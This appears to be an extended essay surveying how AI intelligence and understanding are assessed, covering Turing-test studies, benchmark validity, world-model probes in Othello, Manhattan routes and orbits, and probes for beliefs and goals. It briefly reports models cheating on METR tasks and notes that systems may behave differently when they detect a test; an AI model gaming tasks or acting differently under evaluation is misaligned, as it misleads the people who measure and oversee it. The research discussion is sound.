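The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known recent version of Turing's game. They released their first results in 2025 and published a longer account in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. According to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), each judge typed to a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The first experiment used 126 students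 at the University of California San Diego, and the second used 158 people recruited online.

Jones and Bergen told some models only that they were taking part in a Turing test. Others also received a persona prompt telling them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, as a baseline. They later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations.

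| System | Judged human after 5 minutes | Judged human after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | – |

Each judge had to choose between the machine and a real person, so a machine that nobody could tell from a person would score about 50%. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person.

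Jones and Bergen did not conclude that the models have human intelligence or consciousness. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Judges mostly made small talk and tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. Bergen doubts that Turing had such traits in mind, though Turing gave his imaginary witness a mistake in addition, so he had at least seen that errors could help a machine pass as human. But the scores support Bergen's reading. GPT-4o can write working programs and ELIZA does little more than follow simple reply rules, yet judges picked ELIZA as the human slightly more often.

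The persona prompt can be compared with coaching, for which Cronbach and Meehl adopted a rule from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. A coached pupil's higher test score still reflects ability if the pupil's schoolwork improves too, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of ability. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score, and it is hard to see how it could have made the model better at anything except seeming like a particular sort of person. Someone could reply that a good actor also needs to know which part to play, and that the prompt revealed an ability the model already had. That is a fair point about acting ability, but it also means that the model's 36% without the prompt was no sign of low intelligence. This further weakens the test as a measure of intelligence, since low scores can mislead too.

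*Who are you?* (2026) also says the results depend strongly on the prompt. It cites an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen in which GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, while real people passed in only 66%.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried to reduce the researcher's part in the model's performance. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that human players received and asked it to write its own prompt, adding only that its answers should be about as long as the person's. The game had no time limit and was in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for the model because far less of its training text would be in Finnish. Of the 36 judges who finished, 17 identified the person correctly in their final decisions, 16 chose the model and 3 were unsure.

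The model passed by the study's preregistered standard, which was that the judges should not do significantly better or worse than chance. With so few judges, this standard was easy to meet. The difference between the shares of right and wrong decisions was 0.03, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, so the judges could have been a good deal better than chance. The study is more persuasive about how the judges went wrong. In the 58 rounds where they relied mainly on language, often treating colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they asked about things that language models are known to be good or bad at.

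In an earlier experiment with no limit on conversation length, however, all but one of the participants identified the model. Speech is harder for machines to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people listening to spoken dialogues classified about 73% of them correctly, while nine AI models judging the same dialogues averaged 45%, so the same machine can pass or fail depending on who is judging.

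Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the game tests whether a player can seem a credible member of a particular social world. Sociologists had already used it this way with only human players. In one study, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority, and nobody would take that as evidence about their intelligence. Segersven and Henttonen add that critics who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. That seems right, but it makes a pass evidence of conversational competence. An argument for intelligence in general would still have to cover the abilities that small talk doesn't test.

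### Tests made for people

Many AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule, come from examinations that people take. Such an examination covers a tiny fraction of what someone could ask about a subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that it can still test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways, which examiners know how to detect.

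Suppose people who misunderstand haiku make one of two mistakes. Some think the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when the standard rule is 5, 7 and 5. Others think any three-line poem is a haiku. An examiner can detect both mistakes with one poem of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, because both groups will call it a haiku, so a person who rejects it knows the rule. But a machine might reject that poem and still make a mistake that no person makes, such as miscounting syllables whenever a poem mentions snow.

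Mancoridis and colleagues state the idea formally. An interpretation f of a concept sorts every relevant example into valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, and F_l is the set that language models might have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

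A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers everything in S correctly but its interpretation is not f*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. Mancoridis and colleagues show that a keystone for people is also valid for language models if F_l and F_h are the same. They also claim that tests designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand as people do. Strictly, that doesn't follow, because a model could misunderstand haiku in ways no person does and the examiner's poem could still expose it. To be valid for a model, a test must catch every way the model could misunderstand, and nobody has a list of those ways.

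To find out whether such misunderstandings occur, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

- **Classifying.** The model said whether something was an example of the concept. The overall potemkin rate was 0.55.
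- **Generating.** It produced an example that met certain constraints. The rate was 0.40.
- **Editing.** It changed something so that it became an example or stopped being one. The rate was also 0.40.

GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme.

The researchers doubled the error rate for classifying so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time, counts as 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of the answers were wrong. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same correction to a second, automated measurement. In that measurement, a model that has answered a question correctly writes further questions about the same concept, answers them, and marks its own answers. If it marks an answer wrong, it has made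 a mistake either in the answer or in the marking. After the correction, the lower bound on the potemkin rate is 0.31 across nine models.

In the post's figures, the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also contradicted themselves less. GPT-4o scored 0.32 on incoherence and o3-mini scored 0.02. But o3-mini had a higher potemkin rate, 0.33 against 0.23, so a more consistent model doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes of this kind.

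The comparison with people is a larger difficulty. Mancoridis and colleagues write that "we have faith" that someone who can clearly define a haiku has understood it. But some students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one in a simple game, and if enough do, a definition is not a keystone even for people. Asking people to define and then use the same 32 concepts would show how peculiar the models' failures are. The newest model tested also dates from early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The argument about F_l and F_h still applies to any system whose mistakes nobody has mapped.

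### What 445 benchmarks claim to measure

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in 2025 to see whether their designers had dealt with such questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure, or none, and that slightly fewer than half were published without any argument or evidence that they measured it.

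A contested definition does less harm than a missing one if the test's designers state it. Cronbach and Meehl imagined one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the first that it does not. Both can still judge the test if its designers explain what they mean by the word. Branford and Kraft describe a procedure from Wallach and colleagues for making the definition explicit. Researchers start from the various meanings people give a term such as "mathematical ability", choose one exact meaning for a stated purpose, and only then design a test and check it against that meaning.

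Branford and Kraft conclude that the lack of validation makes many benchmarks "largely useless" and misleading. The review doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since a benchmark may measure the right thing even if no one has shown that it does. Their argument about training is stronger. If a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory. Developers can also choose training examples that closely resemble the questions, as critics suspect some have done for the programming benchmark SWE-bench. Applying Gulliksen's rule means checking whether this training also improves the model's work on ordinary software.

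### One name, several procedures

One model can get very different scores on what researchers call the same test. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the successors to Chollet's puzzles, published two results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its choices. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra scored 62.7%. With a second harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task, it scored 99.9% on the same day.

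OpenAI said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize treated the lower score as the one for comparing models, and said it was not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. An article on the technology site The Next Web attributed the higher score to the harness rather than the model. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra has general intelligence.

Both scores can be accurate because they measure different systems, Astra with a general-purpose harness and Astra with one that suits it. The higher score is more useful to a company that will run Astra with OpenAI's features, while someone comparing Astra with a rival needs the lower one. Whether the 99.9% shows greater general ability depends partly on whether those features also help Astra with long tasks elsewhere, which neither score measures. If they help only on ARC-AGI-3, they look more like coaching than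 part of a more capable system.

A strict operationalist would have to say that the two harnesses define two properties, as Bridgman said of measuring length with rods and with light beams. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) notes that a consistent operationalist could not use measurements alone to show that two instruments measure the same property. Anyone who calls both numbers "Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" relies on some further idea of what the benchmark measures.

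METR's evaluators express a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how they counted cheating, and did not regard the figures as robust. Counting cheating runs as successes rather than failures raises the horizon. The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, so most of the result depends on what counts as completing a task. An employer who wants to know what work the model can be trusted to finish should count cheating as failure, while someone studying how far the model can get by any means has reason to look at the higher figures as well.

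### The case for inferring intelligence from performance

The objections so far concern particular tests. Chen, Belkin, Leon Bergen and Danks defended the general inference from performance to intelligence in a comment in the journal *Nature* in 2026. The inference is strongest as an argument to the best explanation:

1. A system does well on many unlike tasks, including new ones for which nobody could have prepared it.
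2. Stored answers, coaching and luck might each explain success on a few of these tasks, but not on all of them.
3. A general ability to solve problems would explain the whole pattern.
4. So the system probably has such an ability, which is what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence".

Cronbach and Meehl's account supports this reasoning. They held that when a construct yields correct predictions about very different kinds of behaviour, another explanation is unlikely to do equally well. We also infer intelligence in other people from what they say and do, usually on much less evidence. A person can make silly mistakes or have no gift for music and still be called intelligent, so a few odd failures should not be enough to stop us from calling a machine intelligent.

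Mancoridis and colleagues' argument weakens the comparison with people, because a few good answers are strong evidence about a person only if we know how people go wrong. It is much less of a problem for the first step, which replaces a short examination with a wide variety of tasks. A defender can add tasks designed to expose the mistakes machines make, and count failures as well as successes. A model that can define a concept but misuses it in a quarter of cases has some ability, though less than its definition suggested.

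Dhar and colleagues would not take the third step. They distinguish generality, which is how well a system performs on average across a range of tasks, from realism about intelligence, which adds the claim that a hidden property explains the performance. A developer who wants a robot that can play handball, badminton and polo can train and test it on all three without supposing that it has any "athletic intelligence". They also warn that an average can hide large differences in performance. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard problems, a system that solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones has the same average as one that solves half of each, but the second will do much better in a job where most problems are hard.

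One argument against treating intelligence as one property is that models' scores on ARC benchmarks do not closely follow their ratings on LMArena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, or their results on practical tasks such as extracting information from text. The LMArena comparison is weaker evidence, because people may prefer an answer for its tone. In a similar case described by Cronbach and Meehl, psychologists first accepted Binet's intelligence test because it tended to agree with teachers' opinions. Later, when a child with a high score struck three teachers as stupid, psychologists looked for something else that was affecting the child's work or the teachers' judgement. The poor match with practical tasks is harder to explain away. If high scores reflect a general ability, systems that do well on one varied set of unfamiliar problems will tend to do well on another,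 and researchers can check this for each new generation of models.

Passing the check would show that a system is intelligent only in the sense of having a capacity. The four steps provide no evidence about experience, and they support a claim about understanding only if understanding is an ability. A realist who accepts every step can still ask how the system produces its answers.

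## Whether good prediction shows the right inner structure

Two astronomers can make the same forecast for Mars in different ways. One follows Johannes Kepler and extends the ellipse that fits the planet's past positions. The other uses Isaac Newton's law of gravitation to calculate how the sun pulls on the planet. If a massive star passed close to the solar system, the planets would leave their ellipses, and only the second astronomer could still predict their motion. Many people would say that she understands planetary motion better, even though both astronomers' ordinary forecasts are the same. Researchers have looked for this difference in AI models trained on games, street routes and orbits, where they know the true structure and can check whether a model has it.

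### Legal moves without a board

A high success rate can show very little about a system's inner structure. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game like Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if its column has room. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs, and a program picks columns at random without keeping any record of the board. If every height from 0 to 1,000 is equally common, all seven columns have room in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of positions, so the program's moves are legal at least 99.3% of the time.

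Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules completely if, in every position, it allows exactly the legal next moves. In their example, a model makes legal moves 99% of the time but still falls far short of that standard. Two boards may allow the same next moves and differ only in what the players can do hundreds of moves later, so testing only the next move doesn't show whether a model distinguishes them.

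### Reading the Othello board

Guessing is much harder in Othello. A player who places a disc flips every line of opposing discs between it and another of their own, and a move that flips nothing is illegal. Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence about Othello came from Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in 2022. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, yet the moves it predicted were nearly always legal.

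To find out whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers used a probe. This is a small separate program that tries to predict some fact from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes its input. For one square of the board, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Feed many games into the model and save the activations from one of its layers after each move.
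2. Label each set of activations with what is on the square: a black disc, a white disc or nothing.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone.
4. Test it on games it has not seen.

Li's probes made very few mistakes, but they might have computed the board themselves. The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could work it out from activations that merely preserve the moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues reduced this worry by using linear probes, which only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. These worked well when the researchers labelled discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

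A probe might find a representation of the board that the model doesn't use to choose moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) imagines an Othello player who keeps hearing suggestions for legal moves, then finds two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that matches the board. If rearranging the seeds changed the suggestions, the player would have good reason to think that the suggestions depended on them. Similarly, when Li and colleagues edited the activations that represented the board, the model's moves changed to match, which is evidence that the model uses that representation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, that the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

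Later work has extended and qualified this result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tried new probing methods on several other language models, and some of the crucial findings held up, according to Friedman and Duede (2026) in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. But Vafa and colleagues found a large difference between two models that Li's group had trained, one on championship games and the other on artificial ones. The two had done about equally well at making legal moves and in tests with probes. Different openings can lead to the same board, and a model that keeps track of the board should allow the same continuations after each of them. The championship model failed this test for most pairs of openings, while the other model did well. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the championship model failed immediately, while the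 other kept playing almost perfectly.

A model may also represent only as much of the board as its task requires. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took models that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them further (fine-tuned them) to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but many of the wrong boards allowed the same next moves as the real ones. The models had still learned something useful about the board. When trained to identify which colour had more discs, a model that had first learned to predict moves reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same kind of network without that earlier training.

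Vafa and colleagues also cite an analysis according to which an Othello model relies on a "bag of heuristics" (many narrow rules) instead of a coherent world model. The two descriptions may be compatible, since many such rules could together track most of the board. Li's editing experiment is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the board, but it doesn't show that the representation is complete or that the model would use it for a new task.

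### Routes through Manhattan

In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues also trained models on turn-by-turn directions based on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. They trained some models only on shortest routes, some on shortest routes on a map with randomly altered distances, and some on random walks through the streets.

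Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal. The models also produced complete, valid routes between pairs of places that were not in their training data, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. A probe of a model's activations could usually identify which intersection the route had reached.

The researchers then compared two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A driver with a map knows that the same streets lie ahead either way, but the models often allowed different continuations for the two routes. In another test, they introduced detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving some way to reach the destination.

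| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Same continuations from the same place | Valid routes without detours | With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn | With a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, distances altered | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, a route of that length has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of including at least one. The shortest-route model's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail.

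To picture what the random-walk model had learned, the researchers drew a map from the routes it produced. They kept the intersections in their true places and added a false street only when the model's directions made no sense without it. The map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers that do not exist. Random errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added them to correct routes at the model's own error rate, the map came out much closer to the real Manhattan.

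The drawing summarizes what the model does, and doesn't show that the model contains a map with flyovers. Apart from the probe, every test in this experiment used only the models' outputs. An interpretivist can therefore accept the whole result and say that the shortest-route models never had a driver's beliefs about Manhattan, because predictions that assume those beliefs fail as soon as the models meet a detour. The probe was a worse guide than the output tests, since it found the right intersection over 90% of the time even in models that could not cope with detours.

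The incoherent map also came from the model that handled detours best. That model still completed 74% of its routes when the researchers replaced each turn with 75% probability. A badly wrong map can therefore be good enough for many purposes, and how much trouble it causes depends on the task.

### Orbits without gravity

The difference between Kepler and Newton inspired the 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues. They trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

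The researchers wanted to know whether the model would use Newton's mechanics when it learned something new. They fine-tuned it on a small sample of true forces to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A model that already represented these quantities should need only a few examples to find the rule.

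The model's force predictions were poor. When the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions, it found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance, whereas under Newton's law doubling a planet's distance from the sun divides the force by four. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method did not cause the inconsistent results. They concluded that the model had learned separate rules of thumb for particular tasks instead of one universal law.

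They also ran a small test on three large language models current in 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the missing forces. Most of the results were poor. But the results are weak evidence of whether such models can apply Newton's law, because the instructions did not identify the numbers as forces.

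Two replies appeared as preprints in February 2026. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accepted the finding and tried to explain it. Vafa's model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate codes, and before training nothing marked neighbouring codes as close together. Even after training, the codes captured the relative positions of points only roughly, and a model needs accurate distances to calculate gravity.

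Liu and colleagues then trained models on exact coordinates in a simpler simulation, and varied how many past positions a model could use:

- **Two positions.** This is enough to work out a planet's current velocity. Linear probes could read the force from the activations almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They read the shape of the ellipse less well, at about 0.9.
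- **One hundred positions.** Probes could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, at about 0.998, but the force only at about 0.9.

The model that used a hundred positions predicted orbits more accurately, because small errors in single positions matter less when a model fits a whole curve. Someone choosing between the two models by their predictions would therefore have picked the one with less of Newton's structure. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian model would cope with situations far outside its training. Their results also suggest that "no world model" is too harsh a description of a model that fits ellipses, since Kepler's account of orbits as ellipses was also a world model.

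Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, dispute the 2025 study's method, arguing that fine-tuning changes what it is supposed to measure. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning made the model discard information that changes along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. This fits the strange formulas in the 2025 study, three of which contain only a mass. They report that they could recover the inverse-square law by using linear probes on the unaltered model, even in solar systems unlike those in its training.

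Their objection shows that failure after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the information was absent, but not that the model was using it. Force is a fairly simple function of distance, so a probe may be able to recover it from activations the model uses only to continue a curve. Vafa and colleagues had said in advance that probes have this limitation, since many different quantities may be readable from the same activations. Nobody in this exchange has run an orbital version of Li and colleagues' Othello experiment, which would mean editing the supposed force inside the model and checking whether the planet's predicted path bends accordingly.

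### From a readable state to a belief

Researchers have also used probes to look for beliefs. They show a language model true and false sentences and train a probe to tell from the activations which are true. A successful probe might be detecting what the model takes to be true, but it might instead be detecting something that usually goes with truth, such as whether many people would write the sentence.

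The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions in 2024 for calling an inner state a belief. As Friedman and Duede summarise them, they are:

- **Accuracy.** The states should be true where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** They should fit together, so that the system does not represent both a statement and its opposite as true.
- **Uniformity.** The same kind of state should represent truth in geography, medicine and every other subject the system deals with.
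- **Use.** The states should help produce what the system does.

An early probe failed badly by these standards. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the method did not carry over to negated sentences, so the probes were not detecting truth in general.

Later work suggests how this can happen. Lennart Bürger and colleagues concluded that language models represent truth along two directions in the space of possible activations. One of them separates true sentences from false ones in general, while the other reverses when the sentence contains a negation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general part contributes 1 and the reversing part contributes 2:

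| Sentence | General part | Reversing part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true) | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| "Paris is in Spain" (false) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| "Paris is not in Spain" (true) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in France" (false) | −1 | +2 | +1 |

A probe trained only on the first two sentences could learn that a positive total means "true", and it would then get both negated sentences wrong. A researcher who trains it on all four will find that only the general part is reliable.

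Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that, in large enough models, a direction in the activations that separates true from false statements in one set of sentences also does so in others. They also found that altering activations along this direction can make a model treat a true statement as false. These results partly meet the conditions of accuracy and uniformity. It is less certain whether models normally rely on the direction, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence on this unclear. An edit can make a model respond to a state that usually has no effect on its output, so a successful edit does not prove that the model ordinarily uses that state.

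### Looking for goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goals raise the same difficulties. They criticise both attempts to measure goals from behaviour and attempts to find them inside a system. Most of their examples concern whether a mouse in a maze wants some cheese.

On the behavioural side, they examine MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which compares how well a goal predicts behaviour with how well chance does. If there is no cheese in the maze, the measure is zero both for a mouse that would run to cheese and for one that would ignore it. Even when there is cheese, running towards it fits many goals. The mouse may want this piece or any piece, now or later, or may only want to stop being hungry. Adding a second mouse makes the calculation much harder, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the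 number of possible strategies grows exponentially.

Looking inside a system for its goals brings other problems. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe trained on one may fail on the other. A system's goal may also depend partly on its surroundings. A mouse that has learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow may have no internal representation of cheese. To show how hard it is to find goals this way, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance.

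They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measure shows only how well a system fits the formal model an observer has chosen. They recommend instead watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the agents' goals are.

The experiment only weakly supports such a general conclusion. The networks only sorted points into two groups, which does not resemble pursuing a goal. The probe also examined their fixed weights, whereas the Othello probes used activations from a running model. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the failure may be due to the kind of probe they used.

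Their argument about rival goals is better, but it shows only that an experimenter can never rule out every rival, because some finer distinctions will always be untested. The experimenter can still rule out some goals by changing the conditions, as with the robot and its charger, for instance by putting a yellow sponge in the maze. And once an observer has specified a goal and a model of the maze, how well that goal predicts the mouse's behavior does not depend on anyone's opinion. That is enough objectivity for an interpretivist who accepts Dennett's real patterns.

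### Labels that need behaviour

Friedman and Duede accept that researchers can learn a lot by looking inside a model. They doubt that this is enough to call an internal state a belief, a desire or an intention, because several such labels may fit equally well until someone tests the system in different settings.

Their best example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, to accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A builder deciding whether she can afford a job may accept the higher of two cost estimates while believing the real cost will be lower. An accepted claim can be true, fit with others and guide action, so it may meet all the conditions for belief that a probe can check. But acceptance changes with the practical stakes, whereas belief changes with the evidence. To find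 out which a model has, a researcher has to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see what the model does.

Researchers may also need to look at behaviour to interpret a finding about an inner mechanism. The philosopher Iwan Williams examined experiments on how a language model writes rhyming couplets. While the model was preparing to end a line with one word, another suitable rhyme continued to affect what it wrote. Williams took this as a reason to doubt that the model was committed to its choice as a person with an intention is. Friedman and Duede answer that people often carry out one plan while keeping a second open. Researchers can't decide between these readings from the mechanism alone, but they could block the preferred word and see whether the model switches smoothly to the other.

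Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields and use them to find objects in the dark. Researchers had long studied the fish's responses to signals that covered the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they learned that prey produces much narrower signals, and by using those they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede want AI researchers to begin the same way, by varying a model's training and instructions, the user's prompts, the tools available to the model and the conversation so far. They favour severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false.

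In one of their examples, researchers asked language models about questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and offered them a choice between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, many of their stated views changed, and their choices changed accordingly. Anyone who deploys such a model has reason to check it again after long conversations, and can do so without deciding whether it has beliefs.

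Friedman and Duede concede that good behaviour in one setting does not guarantee it in another, which is close to Shah's objection to arguing from the intentional stance. They regard this as a healthy limit on what researchers claim. But behavioural tests alone cannot show how a system will behave in every setting, because nobody can try them all and some are too dangerous to try. They also note that a system may behave differently when it detects a test. In such cases, the best evidence available may be a mechanism that researchers have already linked to behaviour in other settings.

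### When there is reason to look inside

Someone who cares only about prediction therefore has good reason to examine a system's internal structure. If two taxi models make legal turns equally often but only one can handle a closed road, a company that wants to use them needs to know which one before a road closes. It may find out by testing the models on detours, or by learning which kinds of structure tend to fail and looking for them in the models. An instrumentalist can do both, and can treat inner structure as just another aid to predicting the system.

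Interpretivists already count a system's failure under changed conditions, such as a detour, as evidence that it lacks the belief in question. What researchers find inside the system can help them decide which conditions to test next.

The orbit experiments show how hard it is for realists about inner states to name the structure that understanding requires, because a model that represents ellipses accurately has captured something true about planets. A probe can also find a structure that the system doesn't use, so even a realist will usually have to change the inner state and see how the behaviour responds.

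Two systems can make the same predictions by different methods. Physicists can calculate an orbit by adding up the effects of a force from moment to moment, or by the principle of least action, which compares whole paths. Programs using these two methods would agree about every orbit, even one disturbed by a passing star, apart from rounding errors. Someone who only wants forecasts has no reason to prefer either program, except perhaps its speed. A realist can still ask whether both programs understand gravity, but would need a theory of understanding to answer, because no forecast would favor one program over the other.
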